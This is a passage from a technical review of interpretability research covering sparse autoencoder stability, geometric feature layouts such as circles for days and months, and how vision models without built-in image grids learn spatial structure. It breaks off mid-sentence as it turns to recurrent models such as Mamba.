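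Wentworth considers three possible reasons. The first is the data, since arbitrary changes would destroy meaningful structure such as which pixels are neighbours. But using this structure brings in the researcher's own knowledge, and the aim is to find what the network has learned. The second is the distribution of weights at initialization. Some sparse coordinates may be so sensitive to the weights that a tiny change in the weights would produce completely different coordinates while hardly affecting the network's behaviour. Wentworth finds ruling out such fragile coordinates the most promising option. The third is the training process, though Wentworth expects it to lead to much the same restriction.

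One reply to the post points instead to the architecture, because activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, create a privileged basis. The commenter expects any preferred basis in the data to disappear at the first linear layer. Another commenter notes that convolution is an exception, since it can scramble the pixels within a window but not move them between distant windows. Token positions in a transformer are a similar exception. According to these replies, the scrambling happens mainly along the channel axis.

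Wentworth answers that ReLU is not enough to fix the coordinates once nonlinear changes are allowed. That is correct, but researchers have good reason to disallow most nonlinear changes. A transformer can absorb a rotation of its residual stream, as in the scrambling experiment, but it generally cannot absorb an arbitrary curved change of coordinates without extra machinery in every layer. A later reply makes this restriction explicit by allowing only changes that leave the result a neural network. It connects the problem to identifiability, meaning whether observations determine a model uniquely, apart from harmless changes. ReLU networks are identifiable up to reordering their units and rescaling them (for example, doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights).

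That result doesn't hold for networks that could compute the same function with fewer units. The commenter suspects that training pushes real networks close to these exceptions, since many of their weights can often be removed without much harm. Identifying a network's units also doesn't identify its features, because a neuron can have several meanings even in a privileged basis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence of neurons with several unrelated meanings in both brains and artificial networks.

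Training can also privilege a basis that the architecture does not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found unusually extreme values in individual residual-stream channels. They provisionally attributed these values to Adam, a training algorithm that scales each weight's updates separately.

If the channels can only be rotated, finding a rotation that makes them sparse is again evidence about the network. The same rotation must apply to every input, and for Gaussian data no rotation gives sparse channels.

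### Unmixing followed by layout

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a standard way of separating mixed signals. It assumes that the recordings are x = As, where the signals in s are independent and not Gaussian and A is an unknown matrix. The first step, whitening, transforms the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlations then provide no further information, and only a rotation remains unknown, as in the two-signal example. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes the outputs least Gaussian.

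ICA returns the signals in no particular order. To arrange them, Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, used a kind of dependence that whitening does not remove. Suppose two signals share a changing volume σ:

s_i = z_i σ

s_j = z_j σ

where z_i and z_j are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The signals are uncorrelated, because a large value of one doesn't predict the sign of the other. But they tend to be large at the same time, so their squares (their energies) are correlated. The covariance of the energies equals the variance of σ². Hyvärinen and colleagues use this correlation as a measure of closeness.

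Conceptually, this is unmixing followed by layout, but their algorithm does both at once. It places the signals on a fixed grid and looks for the rotation that maximises

Σ_t Σ_j G(Σ_i h(i, j) s_i(t)²)

where h(i, j) is 1 if positions i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. One suitable choice is G(y) = −√y. Two signals with energy 1 then score −√2, or about −1.4, if they share a neighbourhood, and −2 if they fall in separate ones. The algorithm therefore places signals that are active together close to each other.

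On artificial data with 20 signals arranged in a ring, the algorithm recovered both the signals and which ones were neighbours. When Hyvärinen and colleagues gave it neighbourhoods that were too small, it recovered the right order only in patches. They also applied it to small pieces of nature photographs. The signals it found there resembled edges, and neighbouring signals had similar properties, such as orientation and location. The correlation between the signals' energies fell with distance on the grid and then levelled off.

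The two-dimensional grid was an assumption, chosen because it is easy to display. The method will arrange signals on a grid whether or not they have a two-dimensional layout, so the resulting map is little evidence that they do. Pierce and Kuipers' program, by contrast, calculated the number of dimensions from the robot's readings.

### Sparse autoencoders as the unmixing step

ICA in this form can return at most as many signals as there are channels, which is too few if a network stores more features than that. A sparse autoencoder does not have this limit. For an activation vector h, it computes

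z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where σ is now an activation function that makes most of the entries of z zero. Each entry says how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_dec gives its direction. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping z sparse. In the two-signal example, a dictionary that contains the original axes in both directions needs only one active feature in about 95% of the cases where anything is active. Most other pairs of axes would need two.

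The separation is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which a dictionary of 16 million features replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4. This made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. An autoencoder's training data also affect which features appear. Autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat conversations had one.

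A more basic problem is that two training runs can produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart in both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The runs shared 42% of 32,768 features on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings, so any single run probably misses some worth knowing about. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which suggests that scale may not make the results converge.

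Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability feature by feature. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared in the other runs, using decoder directions alone. The average was about 75%. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The type of autoencoder mattered a lot:

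| Type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps the k most active features) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type reproduced the activations least accurately. More training made TopK's features more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

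The unstable features contributed much less to the model's predictions. Removing them did less damage than removing stable features, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

Although the unstable features did not reappear individually, together they filled much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not random. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data that had 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. A sum of vectors within a plane can be split into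 other vectors in many ways, so the data determine the plane but not the directions in it. Some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

The most useful control was a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of its features could still score highly, but very few of the features were stable across runs. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has recovered something the network learned, and stability is better evidence. Pooling the most stable features from several runs and training briefly gave a more reliable dictionary with almost no loss of accuracy, though it required extra runs.

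### Circles for days and months

Features may also have a layout of their own. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for one in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They grouped a sparse autoencoder's features by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and plotted the result along the directions in which it varied most. In GPT-2, one group produced a circle of the days of the week in the right order, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. They also ranked 1,000 groups automatically by how hard they were to split into simpler features. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively.

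They then tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Changing the position on the circle, while replacing everything else at that token with an average, affected the answer almost as much as copying the whole layer from another prompt. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only eight of the questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to use it for these calculations.

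The circles probably come from language, not from the transformer. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that this symmetry produces circles in word embeddings, which are simple models that give each word one vector based on the words it appears with.

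Four seasons show why. Suppose that, relative to chance, a season's association with itself is 1, with each neighbouring season 0.2, and with the opposite season −0.4. The table of associations is

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spring** | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Summer** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| **Autumn** | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Winter** | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

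Its two strongest patterns are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), each with an eigenvalue of 1.4. Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons form a loop in calendar order. The same calculation for the 12 months gives sines and cosines, which place the months on a circle. Multidimensional scaling, which was used to make the sensor maps, factorises a table of products in the same way, so training on text in effect performs a version of the sensor calculation on words.

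Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and in large language models. The months still formed a circle when they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory, from the statistics of chords. These results are evidence against attributing such geometry to the architecture, since a very different model trained on the same text should develop similar shapes.

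### The space between the days

A circle of the days of the week suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday also mean something, perhaps a time of day. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since the phrase "very late on Monday" moved the model's vector towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea in three models and reported mainly on Llama-3.1-8B.

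Pushing the vector for a day around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 had a small effect on later layers near each of the seven days and a large effect between them, so the output changed in jumps. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved the vector about as much as clock times did. In prompts where the model had to predict an hour, moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

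Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the vector towards the centre of the circle and did not fill the gaps either. In ordinary web text, the vectors for each day were widely scattered, mostly because context shifted all seven days' vectors together. After the researchers subtracted this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

Gupta and colleagues could still recover the order of the days. In every circle they fitted, the shortest of the 360 possible closed routes through the seven average vectors followed the calendar. Distances can therefore show which features are neighbours without showing that the space between them has a meaning. A map of separate light sensors has the same limit, since it contains no readings from the gaps. Days are discrete, though, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous concept such as colour would behave differently. They also caution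 that low sensitivity to a push may not reliably mark the states a model normally uses.

### Curves and a torus

A model's count of the characters in a line of text is a better candidate for a continuous layout. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so usually two features are active at once, and they get wider as the count rises. Place cells in animal brains, which respond to particular locations, divide up space in a similar way.

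The researchers also averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features alone reproduced the curve closely. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed where the model broke the line.

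Gurnee and colleagues used labels to find this curve, since they knew the count at every token. The overlaps might have been enough to order the ten features, just as the strongest correlations linked the five shuffled sensors into a chain, but the researchers did not need to try. They note that the approach is straightforward for known continuous variables and much harder for complex concepts that nobody knows how to parametrise.

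A study in neuroscience relied less on labels. A grid cell is a neuron that fires when a rat is at any of many places, which form a triangular pattern across the floor. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal Topology of Population Activity in Grid Cells*, recorded hundreds of these cells and treated their joint activity at each moment as a point in a high-dimensional space. They then used persistent homology, a technique that counts the loops and cavities in a cloud of points across a range of scales. The cloud had two independent loops and one cavity, matching a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The torus was also present while the rats slept, when they were not moving through space. Wentworth's argument leaves this type of structure intact, because smooth changes of coordinates cannot add or remove a loop.

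### Grouping features by their activity

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the sensor method on internal features. It covers concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week, whose activations in Llama-3.1-8B form low-dimensional curved shapes. The sparse autoencoders mostly covered each shape with many overlapping features, each responding to a small part of it, although a few features could in principle span the space that contains the whole shape.

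To recover a shape, a researcher must find out which features belong to it. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on three features from each of three known shapes. Ordinary correlation failed to separate the groups, and so did the similarity of the features' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used. The clearest results came from how often one feature is active when another is, and from an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It records each feature as s_i = 1 when active and −1 when inactive, and fits

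p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_(i<j) J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The numbers h_i account for how often each feature is active. The coupling J_ij then measures the direct relation between two features, after allowing for all the others.

A strong coupling of either sign can mean that two features belong together. Features that jointly span a shape are active together and have positive couplings. Features that cover separate parts of a shape have negative couplings because they exclude each other. For example, a temperature cannot be both freezing and boiling. Le Roux and colleagues ignored the sign of correlations between pixels for a similar reason.

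The method separated temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found an unexpected group that tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery unreliable, because many features respond to parts of several shapes. They regard it as a workaround until researchers develop methods that look for whole shapes from the start.

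### Which conditions for mapping sensors hold

| Condition | Internal features |
|---|---|
| Each unit carries one signal | fails for raw channels; partly restored by sparse autoencoders |
| The arrangement is the same for every input | holds within one trained model and dictionary |
| Neighbours have related readings | holds, but the relation may be mutual exclusion |
| The relation weakens with distance | holds for months; fails for some other features |
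| The layout has few dimensions | holds for single concepts; unknown for a whole dictionary |
| Every unit varies | holds, but features are rarely active |
| The data are varied | usually within the researcher's control |

Maps based on joint activity fail most clearly on distance. Bhalla and colleagues found that, for calendar years, most autoencoders learned features for the last digit. A feature for the digit 7 responds to 1967, 1977 and 1987, so the map would place those years close together, as it would the two eyes in a set of centred portraits. This misrepresents the distance between the years, but it might be faithful to the model, which could well represent years with the same last digit as similar.

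The number of dimensions is a larger unknown. A camera's pixels all share one layout, but nobody has shown that a dictionary's features for months, colours, punctuation marks and thousands of other things fit on a single map. Small separate maps may be enough. However, Sharkey and colleagues warn that current methods could face a fundamental problem if understanding a network requires knowing the relations among all its features.

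Rare activity is only a practical difficulty. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, a stable feature was active on 0.44% of tokens on average. Two unrelated features with that frequency would both be active on about one token in 52,000, or roughly 19,000 times in the billion tokens used to train each autoencoder. That is plenty to detect whether a pair coincides more or less often than chance. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, which is few enough to count.

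The no-recovery premise is therefore partly right about internal channels. Researchers can recover many features and some of their neighbours, but not a complete or unique list, and this takes much more work than it does for pixels. This is already true of current transformers. Their channels never had an order that came from the input, so a future model with less built-in structure would not lose one.

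Errors are also harder to detect than with sensors. Le Roux and colleagues could compare their map with the true grid, and maps of days and months can be checked against the calendar. A newly discovered group, such as the one for scientific uncertainty, has no known correct arrangement to compare with. The best available check is to move the model's activations along the proposed map and see whether its behaviour changes in the predicted order.

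## Vision models with no built-in image grid

The scrambling test doesn't show what happens when designers never build in a layout. Several vision models have almost no built-in layout. Researchers can inspect them to answer two questions: whether a network learns which parts of an image are neighbours, and whether someone who doesn't know the layout can recover it from the network. Most published pictures are evidence only on the first question, because the researchers used the true grid to draw them.

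### Position embeddings that come to match the grid

A vision transformer's learned position embeddings start out with no information about the image's rows and columns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues examined them after training, in a large model that cuts each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. They compared the embeddings p_i and p_j of two patches by their cosine similarity:

cos(p_i, p_j) = p_i · p_j / (‖p_i‖ ‖p_j‖)

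Comparing one patch with all 49 gives 49 numbers, which the paper shows as a 7×7 heat map. The paper does this for every patch and arranges the 49 maps in the same 7×7 grid.

Patches closer together in the image tended to have more similar embeddings. Patches in the same row or column also had similar embeddings, and larger grids sometimes showed a wave-like pattern. The exact pattern depended on the training settings.

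Giving the model more help with the grid did not improve its accuracy. In a test that fitted a linear classifier to five images per class, a medium-sized model scored 64.2% with ordinary learned position embeddings and 64.0% with embeddings built from separate row and column parts. Dosovitskiy and colleagues argue that the model had already learned the two-dimensional layout, and suspect that a 14 by 14 grid is small enough to be easy to learn. The model scored 61.4% without any position embeddings, so it could do much of the task without knowing where the patches were.

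The table of similarities resembles the table of correlations between pixels, so someone given the embeddings in an unknown order could try the sensor-mapping methods on them. Plain multidimensional scaling would distort the map, because patches that share a row or column can be more similar than patches that are much closer together. Suppose the similarity of two patches is the average of a row part and a column part, each equal to 1 at distance zero, 0.6 at distance one, 0.2 at distance two and 0 beyond that. Direct neighbours then score 0.8 and diagonal neighbours 0.6. Patches at opposite ends of a row score 0.5, while patches two rows and two columns apart score only 0.2. Isomap should do better, because it relies on the strongest links, which mostly join true neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did not try either method.

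*Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, 2022) gives a partial theoretical explanation of why training produces such embeddings. It analyses a simplified vision transformer whose attention depends only on the position embeddings. Several solutions to the model's classification task would have worked equally well on new images, but training led to one that reflected the spatial structure of the data. The proof covers only this simplified model, but in experiments on ImageNet and three smaller datasets, a transformer with the same restricted attention performed about as well as an ordinary one.

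Attention patterns also show some locality. For a patch i at location x_i, the attention distance is

D_i = Σ_j a_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖

where a_ij is the attention weight that patch i gives to patch j. Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged this over 128 images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended mainly to nearby patches, while others already covered most of the image. The distance grew with depth. When a convolutional network processed the image first, strongly local heads were less common, which suggests that they do a similar job to early convolutional layers.

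### The Perceiver

Cutting an image into patches still groups neighbouring pixels by hand. The Perceiver, which Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Perceiver*, takes individual pixels as input and has no convolutions. Comparing all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image with each other would require about 2.5 billion attention scores per head in every layer. The Perceiver avoids this with cross-attention, in which a small array of vectors attends to a large one:

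1. The model starts with 512 learned vectors, called the latent array, which are the same for every image.
2. Each latent vector produces a query, and each pixel produces a key and a value. The dot product of a query and a key is the score for that latent vector and that pixel.
3. As in ordinary attention, the scores set the weights for a sum of the pixels' values. The model adds the result to the latent vector (after a learned transformation).
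4. The latent vectors then exchange information through six ordinary transformer blocks.

One round of cross-attention needs 512 × 50,176 scores, or about 26 million. The best model for ImageNet, a standard dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, repeats steps 2 to 4 eight times.

The Perceiver's architecture has no built-in image grid, but its standard input includes a code for each pixel's position alongside its colour. For each of the pixel's two coordinates x, scaled to run from −1 to 1, the code contains x itself and the values sin(f_k π x) and cos(f_k π x) at 64 frequencies f_k. The full code has 258 numbers per pixel. Jaegle and colleagues argue that this is still more general than convolution, because the network can learn to use the code or ignore it.

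They tested how much different models rely on a built-in grid by applying one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every ImageNet image. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer with 16 by 16 patches. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly:

| Model | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5 | 39.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.7 | 61.7 |
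| Transformer on 64 by 64 pixels | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Perceiver, standard position code | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Perceiver, learned positions | 70.9 | 70.9 |

The researchers attached the position code to the pixels before shuffling them, so in the first four rows each pixel kept its true coordinates. The Perceiver's score stayed at 78.0 because a weighted sum over pixels is the same in any order, so the result is no evidence that the Perceiver can discover a layout. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 also received the coordinates, and probably made some use of them, since both models did far better than chance. But the coordinates did not make up for losing the neighbourhoods that their architectures rely on.

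The last row is more informative about learning, because each pixel's position code starts as 128 random numbers and nothing in the model specifies that the image has two dimensions. That version still classified 70.9% of images correctly. The researchers used one round of cross-attention instead of eight because training was unstable with eight, and this accounts for a small part of the gap from 78.0%. A one-round model with the standard code scored 76.7%, so the learned code probably accounts for about six points of the gap.

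A false grid can also reduce accuracy. Jaegle and colleagues took a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, each made up of about 2,000 points, and placed the points at random on a two-dimensional grid. The Perceiver classified 85.7% of the shapes correctly, compared with 66.3% for ResNet-50. Vision transformers scored 59.6% with 16 by 16 patches and 78.9% with 2 by 2 patches, so they did better when each patch grouped fewer unrelated points. PointNet++, a specialised model, scored highest at 91.9%.

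### What the Perceiver's attention maps show

Each of the 512 latent vectors has a score for every pixel, so its scores can be drawn as a map of the image. Jaegle and colleagues drew the raw scores because the final weights were very sparse and hard to interpret. For a photograph of a dog, several maps from the first round clearly showed the dog, even though the researchers had not laid the maps over the photograph. Maps from later rounds looked like plaid, with bands of various widths.

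The position code can explain such patterns. A key is roughly a weighted sum of a pixel's colour and its position code, so a score can contain terms like

a cos(f π x) + b cos(g π y)

where x and y are the pixel's coordinates. The first term makes vertical stripes and the second makes horizontal ones, and together they make plaid. Networks with learned positions did not have this pattern, so Jaegle and colleagues attribute it at least partly to the code. A reader who took the plaid as a discovery about dogs, or about vision, would be misled by the way the designers wrote down coordinates. Outlines in some heat maps of convolutional networks mislead in a similar way.

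The latent array creates a different problem for interpretability because its rows don't correspond to places in the image. A method like Grad-CAM therefore has no grid of cells to lay over the photograph, and sorting the 512 rows would not create one. A researcher can still find out which pixels a latent vector attends to, as the dog maps show, or change parts of the input and measure the effect. But after the first round, each latent vector also contains information from the others, so its latest attention map doesn't show where all of its information came from.

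### One token per pixel

Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, removed the patches from an otherwise ordinary vision transformer. Each pixel became a token with a position embedding that started out random. They compared this model with one that used 2 by 2 patches, on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels:

| Model size | 2 by 2 patches | Single pixels |
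|---|---|---|
| Small | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| Base (ViT-B) | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| Large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

The pixel version also did better at estimating depth, a task that depends heavily on spatial relations. Its typical error was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for the other version.

These results suggest that a transformer doesn't need a locality prior to classify small images well, but they don't show that removing the prior helps in itself. An image of this size has 784 pixels but only 196 patches, so the pixel model had four times as many tokens and did much more computation. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the number of tokens fixed by shrinking the image along with the patches, the pixel version performed worst.

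Shrinking a photograph averages neighbouring pixels, which could reintroduce locality. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by copying single pixels from the original photograph instead. The patch model fell from 75.7% to 70.5%, but the pixel model fell only from 76.1% to 75.6%.

Accuracy is better evidence of a learned layout for a pixel transformer than for one that uses patches. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on full-size images, a transformer with 16 by 16 patches reached 81.2% with no position embeddings, against 82.8% with learned ones. It could recognise many objects from the contents of the patches without information about how they fit together. A pixel transformer without positions would have only an unordered collection of colours, which is very unlikely to be enough to tell a thousand classes apart. The pixel transformer that reached 76% must therefore have learned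 a good deal about how the pixels relate to one another.

The models' attention patterns support this. In its early layers, the pixel model attended more to small groups of nearby pixels than the patch model did, and in its middle layers attention spread over larger areas. With the central pixel as the query, some early attention maps also highlighted the foreground object. These maps are weaker evidence about layout because the paper shows selected layers for a few images, and colour alone can often separate an object from its background.

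A second measure complicates the picture of local attention. The attention offset is the distance from a pixel to the centre of the area it attends to. If the centre is the weighted average location, then

O_i = ‖Σ_j a_ij x_j − x_i‖

A pixel that attends equally to its left and right neighbours has an attention distance of 1 and an offset of 0, while one that attends only to a pixel ten places away has a distance and an offset of 10. Nguyen and colleagues found large offsets in the first layer and suggested that the model was attending to small, distant regions. Attention distance can't show that these regions are small, because it measures how far away they are, not their width. A head's average distance is at least as large as its average offset, so the heads with local attention are probably not the ones with large offsets.

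Later research has extended the accuracy result to larger images. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that performance kept improving as patches shrank to single pixels, with up to 50,176 tokens per image. This held for several vision tasks and for Mamba, a type of model that does not use attention. *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026) applies the idea to estimating forest canopy height and notes that training with so many tokens is still difficult.

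### Shuffling pixels across patches

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues kept the 16 by 16 patches but swapped pixels between them, using the same swaps for every image in training and testing. Each token still held 256 pixels, but they came from all over the image. When almost every pixel had moved, accuracy fell 25.2 points, from 82.8% to 57.6%, compared with 1.6 points from removing the position embeddings.

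Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weight sharing explains why scrambling patches does so much harm while removing them does none. A vision transformer turns every patch into a vector with the same matrix. In an ordinary image, the first two pixels of every patch are neighbours, so one set of weights can detect an edge between them anywhere. After the shuffle, the first two pixels might come from the sky and a shoe in one patch, and from a tree and a car in the next. No single matrix suits all these arrangements. In the pixel transformer, the shared matrix only has to turn one pixel's colour into a vector, so the same matrix works equally well everywhere.

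The loss was far from gradual:

| Pixels moved | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 82.8% |
| 4.0% | 81.9% |
| 39.9% | 80.5% |
| 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 99.6% | 57.6% |

An average patch still has about 52 of its 256 pixels in their original places when 79.7% of the pixels are moved, but only about one when 99.6% are moved. Shared weights can detect the same patterns in the 52 remaining pixels, so the sudden drop fits the weight-sharing explanation, which Nguyen and colleagues present as a hypothesis. The drop also fits a simpler explanation, that the remaining pixels preserve enough locality.

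The result matters for interpretability because "no built-in grid" can describe very different models. A pixel transformer has no built-in assumption about which pixels are neighbours and can learn which ones are. The shuffled patch model has a wrong assumption built in, and training only partly overcomes it.

### Local filters in fully connected networks

Fully connected networks have neither locality nor weight sharing. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, measured what each property contributes by training three versions of a shallow network on CIFAR-10. The convolutional version scored 87.1%, the version with local connections but no weight sharing scored 85.9%, and the fully connected version scored 78.6%, so locality accounted for most of the difference.

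Neyshabur then tried to make the fully connected network learn locality, using a method called β-LASSO. Each training step has two parts:

θ ← θ − η(∇f + λ sign(θ))

θ ← 0 if |θ| < βλ

Here θ is a weight, η is the step size and ∇f is the gradient of the error. The λ term pushes every weight towards zero, and the second line sets weights that are already small to exactly zero. With λ = 0.00001 and β = 50, for example, the cutoff is 0.0005. The formulas contain no terms for images or neighbours.

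β-LASSO raised the fully connected network's accuracy to 85.2%, close to that of the locally connected version. Most first-layer weights became zero, and each unit's remaining weights were concentrated in one area of the image. With ordinary training, units used the whole image, although their weights for neighbouring pixels tended to be similar. Shuffling the pixels did not change β-LASSO's performance, so the network had learned the neighbourhoods from the data.

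Sparsity is a prior too, but it is much more general than a grid, as is the assumption that correlated pixels are close together. A related method, iterative magnitude pruning, repeatedly trains a network and deletes its smallest weights. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) studies how this method produces local filters in fully connected networks without a sparsity penalty.

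Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, got local filters with neither a penalty nor pruning, but only on artificial images. They started with random values z whose correlations weakened with distance, and computed each pixel as

x = ψ(gz) / Z

where ψ is an S-shaped function and Z keeps the variance at 1. A large g pushes most pixels towards one of two extreme values, which creates sharp edges. A network with 100 hidden units had to tell images with short-range correlations from images with longer-range ones. After training, about half the units used only a small region of the image. The other half had wave-like patterns across the whole image. In networks with more units, the centres of the local filters were spread across the input, and in a one-dimensional version the filters closely resembled those of a convolutional network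 trained on the same task.

To measure how concentrated a unit's weights w_i were, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σ_i w_i⁴ / (Σ_i w_i²)²

The ratio is 1/784, or about 0.001, if all 784 weights for a 28 by 28 image are equal, and 1/9 if nine weights are equal and the rest are zero. Like Colin and colleagues' measure of locality, it doesn't depend on whether the pixels with large weights are neighbours. Ingrosso and Goldt could see that these pixels were neighbours because they arranged the weights on the known image grid.

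They then repeated the experiment with Gaussian images that had exactly the same correlations between pixels but no sharp edges. The network classified these almost as well, but all its units had wave-like patterns instead of local filters. Correlations alone were not enough to produce local filters, just as they are not enough to separate signals that have been mixed by a rotation.

Non-Gaussian inputs don't guarantee that a network will learn local filters. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) derives equations for how a single unit's weights change early in training. Local filters formed most readily when each pixel took one of two extreme values. Lufkin and colleagues also correctly predicted that these filters would not form when the inputs followed elliptical distributions, even ones far from Gaussian. Ingrosso and Goldt note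 that fully connected networks don't develop convolutional structure unaided in ordinary image classification, so these findings explain how locality can emerge but don't show that it usually will.

The layout of an input can be recovered from data even when a network's own units are not local. In the Gaussian experiment, the network had no local filters, but the correlations between its input pixels still weakened with distance. A researcher with only the shuffled images could therefore have recovered the grid with the methods used for unlabelled sensors.

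### Reading a learned layout from outside

The clearest evidence that an outsider can read positions from a network's activations comes from privacy research. In some systems, a device runs the first layers of a vision transformer and sends the patch vectors to a server, which runs the rest. Programs that try to reconstruct the private image from these vectors usually assume that they arrive in spatial order, so shuffling the vectors can disrupt them. *Position Matters* (2026) describes an attack that counters shuffling by first training a predictor to identify each vector's original place in the grid. A transformer-based predictor stayed highly accurate through the layers of the model.

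*Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) applies a similar idea to search systems that store a scanned page as one vector per patch. The attacker runs the same publicly available encoder on public pages, where the order of the vectors is known. On a grid with n columns, vector i comes from row ⌊(i − 1)/n⌋ and column (i − 1) mod n, counting rows and columns from zero. With 14 columns, for example, vector 16 comes from row 1 and column 1. The attacker uses these positions, which need no hand labeling, to train a transformer that estimates each vector's row and column from the whole unordered set. A standard matching algorithm then assigns every vector to a different cell.

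The attack processes the whole set of vectors together because a vector's neighbours help determine its position. A small network that processes one vector at a time was less effective. That may help explain why Darcet and colleagues' linear probes, which also used one vector at a time, identified a patch's position less than half the time.

This kind of recovery is much easier with examples whose correct answers are known. *Position Matters*, the attack on document indices, and *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) all rely on such examples. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* trains networks to undo a fixed shuffle of an image's pixels by comparing their output with the original images. Networks whose spatial filters stayed at their random starting values did this almost as well as fully trained ones. Running a vision model on ordinary photographs produces as many of these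 examples as needed, but nobody can make them for sensors whose arrangement is unknown.

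## Whether current methods carry over to other sequence architectures

Researchers developed most interpretability methods for language on transformers that predict the next token. Developers have since built language models that work differently, and trying these methods on them directly tests whether interpretability depends on structure supplied by the architecture. Circuit analysis is an encouraging precedent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that it began on convolutional image networks and that researchers later reformulated it for transformers.

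### A recurrent state in place of attention

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent models. Each of their layers takes in the tokens in order and keeps a memory of fixed size, called the state, which it updates at every token. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, write the update in the second version of Mamba as

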